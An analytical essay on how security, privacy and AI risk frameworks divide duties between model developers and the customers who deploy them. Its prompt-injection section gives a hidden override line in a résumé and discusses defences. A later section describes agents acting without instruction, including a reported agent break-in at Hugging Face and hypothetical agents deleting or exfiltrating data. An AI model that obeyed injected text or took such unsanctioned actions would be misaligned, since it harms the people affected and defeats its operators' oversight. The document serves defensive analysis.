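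The cloud provider always guards the building and replaces broken machines, since customers cannot enter. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine must install the operating system's security updates, while the provider does this for a customer that rents a platform or an application. The customer also has less responsibility for network controls, which limit the traffic that can reach the machines, as it rents more of the finished product. Its responsibility for the application shrinks in the same way, though a platform customer still writes its own program using the provider's tools. The provider may supply the system that checks who is logging in, but even with a finished application the customer typically decides how its staff prove their identity. The customer is always responsible for what data it uploads, who gets an account and whether its employees' laptops are safe.

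This arrangement works largely because the layers are separable. A provider can change the locks on a data centre without affecting a customer's passwords, and update an operating system without knowing what the customer's program is for. The parties can also define most of the tasks in terms an auditor can check, such as installing urgent updates within a set number of days. After an intrusion, activity logs usually show whether the intruder used a stolen password or a flaw in the provider's software.

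The table does not prevent every dispute. In 2019 an intruder copied data about roughly 100 million people through a misconfigured firewall that the bank Capital One ran on Amazon's cloud. Configuring the firewall was the customer's job, and a US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million. But two senators argued that Amazon shared the blame because its competitors had already added a protection against this type of attack. Amazon introduced a stronger defence a few months later. Investigators could trace the failure to a row in the table, but people still disagreed about whether the provider should have made the customer's mistake less dangerous.

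### Where AI strains the model

Much of the cloud table also applies when a developer rents out access to an AI model. The developer still secures its data centres, and the customer protects its accounts and secret access keys. Cloud companies, including Microsoft, have published AI versions of the table. The main difficulty is the model's behaviour, which does not belong to either party's layer alone.

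Fine-tuning, for example, alters the same weights that hold the developer's safety training, so a customer may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. A developer's update to the model can also break a customer's system prompt. Operating system updates can break a customer's program too, but engineers can specify what a program needs from the operating system much more precisely than they can specify how a model should respond to a prompt.

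Some duties are also hard to write as a checklist. A duty to give safe answers about chest pain has no clear end, unlike a duty to install an update, because patients can describe chest pain in endless ways. If the symptom checker wrongly reassures a patient, the cause may be a gap in the training data, an outdated document that the search program retrieved, or the patient's phrasing. Engineers can log the question and the documents, change one of them, and run the model again. They may still find that several changes would each have prevented the answer, and then have to decide how much of the error to attribute to each cause.

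*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), takes a similar view from within the cybersecurity field. It describes the behaviour and vulnerabilities of AI as "more contextual, dynamic, opaque, and harder to predict" than those of other computer systems. It adds that some vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training data, and so are difficult to reduce even after they are found. This supports the claim that deployment matters more for AI, but it is a general judgement, and the draft does not measure how much more.

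### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to process. For example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in a résumé telling the employer's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The applicant doesn't need access to the employer's computers, because the employer gives the résumé to the model.

Many engineers compare this to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field on a web page, and a badly written program passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can stop this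 by sending the program's command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database never runs the contents.

A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whether that text came from the employer or an applicant. Developers can train models to prioritize real instructions, and customers can mark which text is data, but David C expects that neither will ever remove the problem completely. He compares the model to a deputy whom an outsider can trick into using authority the outsider lacks. Since the model is "inherently confusable", he would limit its authority.

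This weakness comes from how the model works, which is the developer's concern, but the customer decides which outside text reaches the model and which tools it can use. According to David C, the damage can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to those tools. If the model can only assign scores, a résumé containing injected instructions might win an unqualified applicant an interview. If the model can also open personnel files and send email, the applicant might learn other people's salaries. A cloud provider can often fix a flaw with an update, whereas a model developer supplies a product with a weakness that it can reduce but probably not eliminate.

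Most of David C's advice is for the people who design and run the application, which usually means the customer. He says they should constrain the system with rules enforced by ordinary code rather than by a model. A model processing an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. They should also log inputs, outputs and tool use, and watch for failed attempts, because attackers often need several tries. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

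That gives customers a strong reason to accept responsibility for permissions, but developers remain responsible too, because many customers will use whatever defaults come with the product. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and approaches, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most applications.

### Harm with no attacker

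Suppose that nobody tampers with the résumé screener, but it marks down every applicant who took time off to care for a child, so a qualified woman loses her chance of an interview. Under FIPS 199, the employer has suffered no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, because the applications stayed private and unaltered and the service kept running. CVSS gives no score either, because there is no security flaw to rate.

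The standard's concept of integrity concerns unauthorised changes to information, so a wrong score would not count as a loss of integrity when the employer authorised the model to produce scores. The American legal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers violations of law and security policies as well as threats to the three properties. Read literally, it might include an unlawful rejection, but a security team would be unlikely to investigate a hiring decision.

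Other software has this gap too. Courts convicted hundreds of branch managers at Britain's Post Office of thefts and frauds they had not committed, partly because of faults in its accounting system, Horizon. No attacker was involved. Security frameworks were never meant to cover every harm software can do, and engineers have other methods for accidents and design errors. The example therefore shows a difference between security and safety, and only indirectly one between AI and other software. The gap matters more for AI because organisations use general-purpose models to make judgements they used to leave to people, with no written rule for an engineer to inspect.

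NIST made the same distinction in May 2026 in its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, which described plans for one stream of work on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. NIST would update its existing cybersecurity guidance to cover the attacks. The work on misuse and malfunction would start from harm, "particularly to national security and public safety", so most unfair hiring decisions would probably get little attention.

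### How NIST is extending its framework

The Cyber AI Profile applies the outcomes of Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to AI and suggests which to prioritise. Its three focus areas are the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues intend it for any organisation that uses AI, whether it builds or buys the technology, and assume that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. They exclude considerations beyond cybersecurity. An employer could use the Profile to protect its résumé screener against injected instructions, but not to check whether the screener was fair.

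NIST released the preliminary draft of the Profile in December 2025, took comments until 30 January, and held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November 2026, it still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments" and had not released a newer draft. NIST is also writing companion guidance that adapts its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including generative AI, single agents and groups of agents, so some of the deployment context is built into the guidance.

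On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which classifies attacks on AI and the defences against them. It groups attacks by the stage of the system's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The new edition concentrates on agents, and comments are open until 18 December. NIST intends it for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern these systems. The classification does not assign duties to any of them, but the stage of an attack can help indicate who should be responsible. The developer is usually best placed to notice that someone has corrupted the training data, while a customer is better placed to control which documents its own service reads.

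The March 2025 edition already goes beyond the traditional properties. According to the OECD, it sorts attackers' goals into violations of availability, integrity or privacy, but also covers misuse of generative AI. A person who tricks a model into giving forbidden instructions may leave the customer's data and service intact, and the victim may be someone outside the organisation. Because the edition classifies attacks, it still doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attacker.

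*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* drops that requirement. NIST wrote the document with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in October 2026. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies, controls or measures may be explicit or implicit, but must serve to define the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

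An agent can cause both at once by breaking into another company's computers without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It can also cause a control incident outside computer security, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine. A near-miss, in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen, has a separate definition.

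The agencies do not count actions that result from prompt injection as control incidents, because they treat these actions as instructed by the attacker. If the coding agent deleted a database it had been told to leave alone, this would be a control incident if the agent did it to finish a repair faster, but an attack if the agent was following an instruction hidden in a file. The damage is the same either way, so someone has to examine the agent's records to find out which it was.

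The ten practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. An organisation should give agents only the access they need and tell them clearly what the limits of their task are. It should be able to stop them quickly and expect them to find and exploit badly configured systems. Staff should practise their response, preserve evidence, and confirm that containment works before restarting an agent. The organisation should then coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Many of these practices refer directly to outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, so the agencies evidently think the Framework's methods still work when the danger comes from the agent itself.

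The résumé screener would still fall outside the definition, because it scores applicants as its operator told it to and bypasses no controls. A symptom checker that wrongly reassures a patient also doesn't take the sort of uninstructed action that the agencies describe. Companies may be able to record such harms in a broader register of risks. In October 2026, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance on managing cybersecurity, privacy and SI risks together, and on expressing them in financial, mission and reputational terms. An employer could then weigh unfair rejections against a data breach on one scale. However, that scale measures harm to the employer, which may be close to nothing if rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down.

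## Privacy frameworks: harm from data use and the roles of those who process it

Privacy specialists start with the people whose data an organisation uses, rather than with the organisation's own losses. They consider what could happen to those people even if every system works as intended.

### Harm without a breach

NIST first published its voluntary Privacy Framework in 2020. NIST (2026) finalised version 1.1 on 8 December, to support its use alongside the Cybersecurity Framework. The draft of the new version, *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson, 2025), describes privacy and cybersecurity risks as overlapping. A thief who copies patients' files causes both a security incident and a privacy problem. Smart electricity meters that work as intended can cause a privacy problem without a security incident, because they record a household's power use in enough detail to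 give insight into what people do at home. Some communities objected to the meters for that reason.

Anderson and colleagues use the term "problematic data action" for any operation on data, whether collecting, keeping, generating, using, disclosing or disposing of it, that could adversely affect individuals. The effects range from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, economic loss and physical harm. This definition includes the résumé screener's unfair rejections, which the security frameworks did not cover.

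The framework keeps the three security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability and adds three of its own. Predictability means people and operators can make reliable assumptions about how a system handles data. Manageability means someone can change, delete or selectively disclose data. Disassociability means a system can process data without linking them to individuals beyond what its operation requires. A general-purpose model tends to do badly on predictability and manageability. Neither the recruiter nor the applicant can confidently predict what it will infer from a résumé, and an engineer cannot delete one person's data from its weights as easily as from a spreadsheet.

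### Whose loss counts

In the draft's risk model, an assessor multiplies two quantities:

**Privacy risk = likelihood of a problematic data action × its impact**

Anderson and colleagues define likelihood as a "contextual analysis" of whether a data action will probably create a problem for a representative group of people. The assessor considers the organisation and its reputation, how visible the processing is, and who the people are and how sensitive they consider the data. Impact falls first on individuals. The organisation may then suffer through fines, lost customers or a damaged reputation.

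NIST's worksheets score likelihood and impact from 1 to 10 and multiply them to get the risk. Suppose the résumé screener infers that an applicant has epilepsy from a two-year career gap and voluntary work for an epilepsy charity. If we invent scores of 6 for likelihood and 8 for the impact on her, the risk is 48. In the symptom checker, where a patient shares the same fact to get advice, the likelihood might be only 1 and the risk 8.

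Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that organisations do not experience these problems directly and may find the impact hard to assess. The worksheets therefore use the organisation's own costs, such as penalties and lost reputation, to help it estimate the impact on individuals. The framework includes the applicant's loss by definition, but this scoring can understate it. An employer that expects nobody to discover the inference could score the impact at 1, which would lower the risk from 48 to 6 with no change for the applicant.

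An organisation can respond to a privacy risk by reducing it, avoiding it, accepting it or sharing it. It can share risk with other companies through contracts, and with individuals through privacy notices and requests for consent. The framework suits any organisation that handles data, whatever its role, and like the Cybersecurity Framework it leaves the parties to agree on who does what.

### What version 1.1 covers on AI

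Version 1.1 of the NIST Privacy Framework has a new section on AI, which covers machine learning, large language models and automated tools that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details*). Developers might train a model on data collected without consent or with inadequate safeguards. After release, the model might infer private facts that people never disclosed, or its decisions might reflect biases in the training data. NIST advises teams that develop or deploy a model to assign responsibility for privacy, review their policies as the system changes, and decide how much personal data the model needs. Because this advice addresses developers and deployers together, it does not settle which of them should prevent a harmful inference.

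The 2025 draft also listed attacks that extract information from a model. One is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can reveal that the person was a patient if, for example, all the records came from a cancer clinic. The draft said that AI may affect privacy risk differently depending on the use and context.

Inference is a particular problem for a system that relies on notices. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) points out that an inferred fact goes beyond what the privacy notice disclosed, so the person never had a chance to consider it. He adds that many laws give extra protection to sensitive data such as health records, but AI can derive sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary ones. An employer could delete every medical record it holds and still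 guess from other data that an employee has epilepsy. Treating all data as sensitive would cover that guess, but it would also put strict rules on harmless address lists.

Organisations drew such inferences long before general-purpose AI. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that statisticians at the retailer Target were using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant. Target employed specialists to build that one prediction, whereas a recruiter with a general-purpose model can get a guess about almost anything by asking, or even unintentionally.

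### Contextual integrity

The best-known theory of why the same fact can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, not secrecy. Medicine, work and friendship each have norms about who may tell whom what. Five parameters describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence or for sale.

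Suppose a woman tells the symptom checker that she has epilepsy. The health company sells its records to a data broker, which sells them to an employer, and the employer connects them to its résumé screener.

| Parameter | Symptom checker | Résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The data broker |
| Recipient | The health company | The employer |
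| Information type | Her epilepsy | Her epilepsy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for medical advice | By sale, without her knowledge |

The fact and the person stay the same, but the other three parameters change, and the second flow breaks the norms under which she spoke. No one could have learned this from the label "health data". Some flows of health information to an employer are acceptable. For example, a doctor may certify that a lorry driver is fit to drive, under rules the driver knows about. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as suspect unless someone shows that the new flow better serves the values and purposes of the setting.

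An inferred fact is harder to describe. If the screener guesses that an applicant has epilepsy, the applicant has told nobody, and no doctor or broker has passed the information on. One could call the screener the sender and the recruiter the recipient, but it is unclear what transmission principle applies to information that had no previous holder. The theory also needs settled norms, which a new service may lack. A patient may expect the symptom checker to keep information confidential, as a doctor would, while the company regards it as an ordinary app. Researchers have nevertheless turned the five parameters into test questions for language models.

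### Controllers, processors and impact assessments

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, assigns duties to organisations according to their role in processing personal data. A controller decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its documented instructions. Two organisations that make the controller's decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree on how to divide their duties, but people can exercise their rights against either one.

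One company can hold different roles for different activities. These are the likely roles in some common arrangements:

| Activity | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on web pages | Developer | Any contractor that collects the pages for it |
| Answering patients on the developer's machines | Health company | Developer |
| Keeping those conversations to train the next model | Developer | None |
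| Repairing a client's database with a coding agent | The client | Software company, which engages the developer as a further processor |
| Screening résumés with downloaded weights | Employer | None |

In the third row, the developer has started using the data for its own purpose. The GDPR then treats the developer as a controller for that use, regardless of how its role is described in its contract with the health company.

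The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. In it, the controller describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to individuals and sets out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before the processing starts. The symptom checker would need an assessment because it uses health data on a large scale. The résumé screener would almost certainly need one because it evaluates people automatically and the employer bases important decisions on the results.

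Such an assessment concerns a planned use, so the customer has to do most of the work. European regulators recognized early on that the customer could not do it alone, and in guidelines from 2017 they suggested that a product's maker could prepare its own assessment, which each controller would then draw on for its particular use. They gave the example of smart meter manufacturers and the utilities that install the meters. A model developer and its customers could divide the work similarly, although a model has far more possible uses than a meter.

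### A customer using an unlawfully trained model

National regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB what happens to a model if its developer had no lawful basis for using the training data. The EDPB published its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December.

Whether the developer's earlier illegality affects the customer depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that large language models do not store any. The EDPB was stricter. It would call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of anyone obtaining such data, intentionally or not, through ordinary queries. The developer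 has to demonstrate this, not merely assert it. If it does, the GDPR does not apply to the operation of the model, and the earlier illegality should not affect the customer. The GDPR would still cover the personal data that patients or applicants then supply.

If personal data remain in the model, the developer and the customer each have to show that their own processing is lawful. Regulators should consider whether the customer appropriately assessed how the developer trained the model. The customer should check, for instance, where the data came from, whether they originated in a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The EDPB expects a more detailed assessment when the customer's use creates greater risks for the people in the training data. In slides presented the following April, the secretariat of the EDPB (2025) said more directly that the controller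 deploying the model "should conduct an appropriate assessment".

A clinic can look up whether a regulator has ruled against a developer, but it cannot audit the billions of web pages used for training. It may rely partly on the developer's word. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lets regulators consider that declaration without treating it as conclusive. The clinic therefore has a duty to check, but the check is fairly limited and will reveal little more than the developer or a court has disclosed.

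The developer's safeguards can also help the customer's legal position. Many companies rely on "legitimate interest", a ground that permits processing without consent if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary, and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. When weighing those rights, regulators should give due consideration to filters or access limits that the developer built in and the customer cannot bypass.

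The heaviest sanction is imposed on the developer but may also affect its customers. If the developer cannot erase just part of the dataset, a regulator may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate, though retraining the model might be enough. A health company that had built its service on the model could lose it despite having done nothing wrong.

In the Opinion, the EDPB calls identifying the roles an "essential step" and mentions that the parties may be joint controllers, but it leaves who holds which role to be decided case by case.

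### Guidance since the Opinion

Regulators have since given developers considerable attention. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for consultation in July, concern private organisations that collect training data from the internet or hire someone else to do so. The EDPB suggests that they consider synthetic data, define precisely what they will collect, and filter out certain categories of data. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the measures also include avoiding websites aimed at minors, and that comments were due by 30 October. The EDPB again leaves the roles of the organisations that build a dataset to be decided case by case.

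The United Kingdom's Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds them broadly in line with the European position, with differences in documentation and in the treatment of specially protected data such as health information. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, reviewed its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The topics it covers include the legal basis for processing, children and automated decisions.

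### Context in privacy and in AI

Privacy frameworks weaken the claim that AI is unusual in having risks that depend on deployment. NIST's draft includes context in its definition of likelihood, Nissenbaum uses context to judge whether a flow of information is wrong, and a European impact assessment examines one planned use at a time. In cybersecurity, a software flaw can be given a base score before anyone considers the setting, but no one could give a useful base score to a piece of personal information, such as the fact that a woman has epilepsy.

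AI risk and privacy risk both depend on context, but AI risk is broader. Data protection law applies only where someone processes personal data, so it does little about a model that explains how to grow a pathogen. A symptom checker that falsely reassures a patient does process her data, and NIST's list of problems includes physical harm, but a privacy team would probably regard the wrong answer as a matter for doctors.

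Predictability is the more important difference. A model can produce facts and judgements that nobody entered, whereas a database returns what someone put into it, and its controller can list the fields and decide who may see each one. The employer that deploys a model knows the context far better than the developer does, but may not know what the model will do there. Databases and models therefore differ more in whether the party who chooses the context can foresee the result than in how much context matters.

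### Where the roles fit AI badly

Data protection law makes the controller primarily responsible because the controller decides why personal data is processed. An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose model makes that decision but lacks much of the control over how applicants are scored. The model's training determines whether a career gap lowers an applicant's score, which the employer may never have considered. The developer, meanwhile, doesn't know about the vacancy.

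EDPB guidance allows a processor to choose "non-essential means", such as particular software or detailed security measures. The controller must decide the essential means, including which data to use, about whom, for how long and who may have access. A model seems to count as software, which would keep the developer a processor. But if a model infers a health condition from a résumé and that inference affects the score, the model has in effect added to the data that the employer uses, though neither the employer nor the developer decided that it should.

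If the developer is only a processor, the employer is responsible for AI behaviour that it can test and constrain but often cannot fix. The GDPR requires controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so the employer should ask for test results and choose another developer if the results are poor. A large bank may be able to get those results, but a firm with thirty staff will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract.

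Treating both as joint controllers would make the developer responsible too, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that category broadly before. In the 2018 *Wirtschaftsakademie* case, it held that a German training company was jointly responsible with Facebook for the data Facebook collected from visitors to the company's page. The company received only anonymous statistics, but it had opened the page and could set criteria for the audience it wanted to measure. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal. Facebook, however, had its own commercial purpose for the data. A developer that returns a ranking and deletes the résumé has no such purpose, so it is much harder to call that developer a controller of the hiring decision.

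The gap is widest for open-weight models. If the employer downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer never handles the applicants' data and is neither controller nor processor for that use. The developer is still answerable for how it obtained the training data. For the model's design, the GDPR has only a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, that encourages product makers to take data protection into account. If the weights contain personal data about strangers, the employer may also have become the controller of that data, with no practical way to find it.

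Agents make these roles even harder to assign because they choose some of their own steps. Suppose the coding agent, told to repair a client's database, copies customer records to an outside service to test its work. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides on a new purpose becomes a controller, but here no person at either company decided to copy the records. Regulators have only recently begun to examine such systems. Jameson reports that the Information Commission opened a call for evidence on agents in October. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been in contact with global technology companies in recent weeks about agents and the training of the models behind them.

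## AI risk frameworks: duties of developers and customers

Under data protection law, an organisation's duties depend on whether it decides how to use personal data. That test works poorly when a model infers facts that nobody requested. AI frameworks need not use it, and they differ in how they divide duties. NIST expects everyone involved to share the work. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assign each task to whoever can do it, while an industry coalition wants exactly one accountable party for each component.

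### NIST's four functions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists 72 outcomes under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome describes a state an organisation should reach, such as having documented roles, but does not specify how to reach it.

Govern applies to the whole organisation. NIST wants senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and staff to keep an inventory of AI systems and plan how to retire them safely. An organisation that relies on a supplier's high-risk system should also have a fallback in case that system fails. For the health company with the symptom checker, this might be a telephone line staffed by nurses.

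Most organisations would turn next to Map, which establishes the context of use. NIST says this step matters because people in charge of one stage of a system's life often cannot see or control the others, so later decisions can undo good intentions at an earlier stage. The employer with the résumé screener would first record its own assumptions and the system's purpose, expected users, setting, and applicable laws and norms. It would then define the task, the limits of the model's knowledge and how people will oversee the output. After comparing benefits with costs and examining the parts it bought from others, it would estimate the likelihood and size of each effect on individuals, groups and society, drawing on public incident reports and experience with similar systems where useful. The employer should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead.

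Context therefore comes before measurement, whereas in CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, it only adjusts an existing score.

Under Measure, the employer tests the screener in conditions similar to actual use. It documents how far the results apply elsewhere and which risks it cannot measure. NIST wants people who did not build the system to take part in assessments, and affected communities to be able to report problems and appeal results. A rejected applicant can appeal only if the employer reveals that it uses a screener.

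Under Manage, the organisation ranks its risks and decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It records the risk that remains for end users and for companies that acquire the system. It monitors any pre-trained model it has built on and gives someone the power to switch the system off. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

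### Who performs the tasks

The outcomes rarely indicate whether the developer or the customer should achieve them. NIST's appendix on the people involved gives more guidance by sorting their tasks into ten groups. Four groups cover stages of the system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The other six, which include testing, impact assessment and procurement, can arise at several stages. Development covers building and testing models. People who do deployment tasks are "responsible for contextual decisions relating to how the AI system is used", which usually means the customer.

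The groups describe kinds of work, and using a general-purpose model splits some of them between companies. Design, for instance, includes stating a system's objectives and gathering its data. The developer of the résumé screener's model gathered the training data long before the employer decided to screen résumés, so neither company did all the design work.

NIST responds by having all the actors share responsibility for a trustworthy system and jointly determine whether AI is suitable for a given purpose. This makes sense when each side has information the other lacks. But the employer and the developer may never have spoken, and if an applicant is wrongly rejected, each can say that the other should have checked.

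### What Appendix B says is different about AI

In Appendix B, NIST lists 14 ways in which AI's risks are new or increased compared with those of traditional software. A few directly concern the setting where a system is deployed. For example, training data may misrepresent that setting or become out of date after deployment.

Most of the others concern prediction and testing. A system may contain billions or trillions of decision points. Changes during training can fundamentally alter its performance, and engineers struggle to predict the failures of large pre-trained models. Testers may not know what to test. Like the comparison with privacy, these points support the conclusion that AI stands out more for its unpredictability than for its dependence on context.

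NIST also wrote in the appendix that earlier frameworks could not adequately manage harmful bias, the risks of generative AI, or models that organisations adapt to a new domain. Part of this criticism is now out of date, because NIST's newer drafts on security and privacy cover several of the attacks that it found missing in 2023. The appendix does not estimate how much greater any of the 14 risks is. In it, NIST also notes that the security, privacy and AI frameworks all set outcomes and tend to group them under a core set of functions.

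### The revision and the plan for critical infrastructure

NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 and is now revising it. The agency's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, has a notice of the revision but no link to a draft, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's outcomes on workforce diversity may therefore disappear, but the instruction does not affect the division of work between developers and customers.

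NIST adapts the framework to particular settings or technologies through profiles. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced one for critical infrastructure. The sectors include energy, water and transport, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

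The planned profile would help operators choose risk-management practices and then communicate their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. This would add to the usual arrangement, in which developers document a model and customers read the documentation. Sheh and Stanley mention the need for systems that fail safely and behave deterministically, always producing the same output from the same input. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a water company might let a model recommend a change in pressure but have an ordinary controller reject any value outside a safe range.

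The two-page concept note invites utilities, developers and others to contribute. It sets no date for the profile and does not say what a developer must do if it cannot meet an operator's requirements.

### Starting from the intended use

A profile for power stations starts with a use of AI and then identifies the risks of that use. This makes the search for risks manageable, because a customer has to consider one service instead of everything a general-purpose model can do. NIST gives hiring as an example of a use that could have its own profile.

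Bank supervisors also start from use. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use SI in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The first of its 16 components is the system's defined purpose and permitted use, and the second is its risk classification. Supplier risk is ninth, so an examiner would begin with what the bank wants to do, regardless of who built the model.

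ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives instead of relying on a standard test. A hospital could then test for missed emergencies, and an employer for unfair rejections, even if both used the same model.

This approach can miss unintended uses, as Berkeley researchers warned NIST in 2021. A bank that assesses its chatbot only as a guide to mortgages may overlook customers who ask it about debt and suicide. NIST's Map function partly addresses this problem, because it includes anticipating risks beyond the intended use.

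Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, want developers to identify a model's reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, along with the effects on people's health, safety and rights. Their examples include disinformation and the spread of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developer thus considers a wider range of things people may do with the model than a customer, who can begin with one service.

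### Berkeley's rule of information, capability and opportunity

The Berkeley profile is voluntary guidance based on NIST's framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. Barrett and colleagues divide the work by means of a rule. An organisation should take on a risk-management task in either of two situations:

1. It has the information, the capability or the opportunity to develop the capability, to a degree sufficient for constructive action.
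2. Its information, capability or opportunity is substantially greater than that of others in the value chain, the series of companies between the model's training and its use.

The word "opportunity" matters because it prevents developers from using ignorance as an excuse. A developer that could easily test its model in Spanish but hasn't done so still has the duty. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid responsibility would be to learn as little as possible.

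The profile is mainly for developers of the largest models. Barrett and colleagues expect them to set limits on unacceptable risk, test for dangerous abilities and judge whether the model could cause catastrophic harm. Developers should also track important risks they cannot yet measure, use controls such as independent audits and gradual release, and report risk factors to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities. They should check or update all of this work before each major decision to continue development or deploy a model.

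Companies that build applications on a model can use the same guidance, although Barrett and colleagues note that it does not cover everything a particular industry may need. Organisations that deploy a model can use the profile to judge how far its developer followed good practice. The rule also applies to these downstream companies, so they take on whatever tasks their knowledge and abilities allow. The profile does not discuss the symptom checker, but the rule would probably divide the work as follows.

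| Task | Party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding languages that the training data cover poorly | Developer | It holds the data |
| Testing whether the model can help make a weapon | Developer | It can test the model without safeguards and hire specialists |
| Keeping the medical guidelines current | Health company | It chose the documents |
| Checking whether patients understand the advice | Health company | It can observe and question them |
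| Testing answers about chest pain | Both | One can test the model, the other the finished service |
| Noticing the same error at many clinics | Developer | It may see the traffic of all its customers |

The last row concerns what Barrett and colleagues call correlated failures. If a thousand employers use one model and it undervalues a particular foreign diploma, all of them may reject an applicant who holds it. Each employer sees only its own rejection, so the developer is better placed to notice the pattern, unless it has published the weights and the employers run the model themselves.

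Because either condition is enough, two organisations can have the same duty. This offers some protection if one of them does its work badly, but it also costs more, and each may skip a test thinking the other has done it. The second condition depends on whose capability is "substantially greater", and a small clinic and a large developer may disagree about that.

### One accountable party for each component

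The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) takes nearly the opposite approach. Companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry group in 2024, so its members have a commercial interest in where duties fall. CoSAI's governing board approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* on 26 May 2026. The framework is meant to stop suppliers and customers from blaming one another after an incident. Its central principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party.

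CoSAI extends the cloud industry's responsibility tables to five layers of an AI system:

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Industry rules, company policy, user training | Organisation that uses the system | AI policy, risk register |
| Information | Data the system uses, and access to it | That organisation and the model provider | Privacy assessments, consent records |
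| Application | The program around the model, including agents | Application developer and agent provider | Safety tests, tests of human override |
| Platform | Services and machines that run the model | Platform provider and model provider | Outside security audits, filter settings |
| Model | Training data and model development | Model provider | Model documentation, red-team reports |

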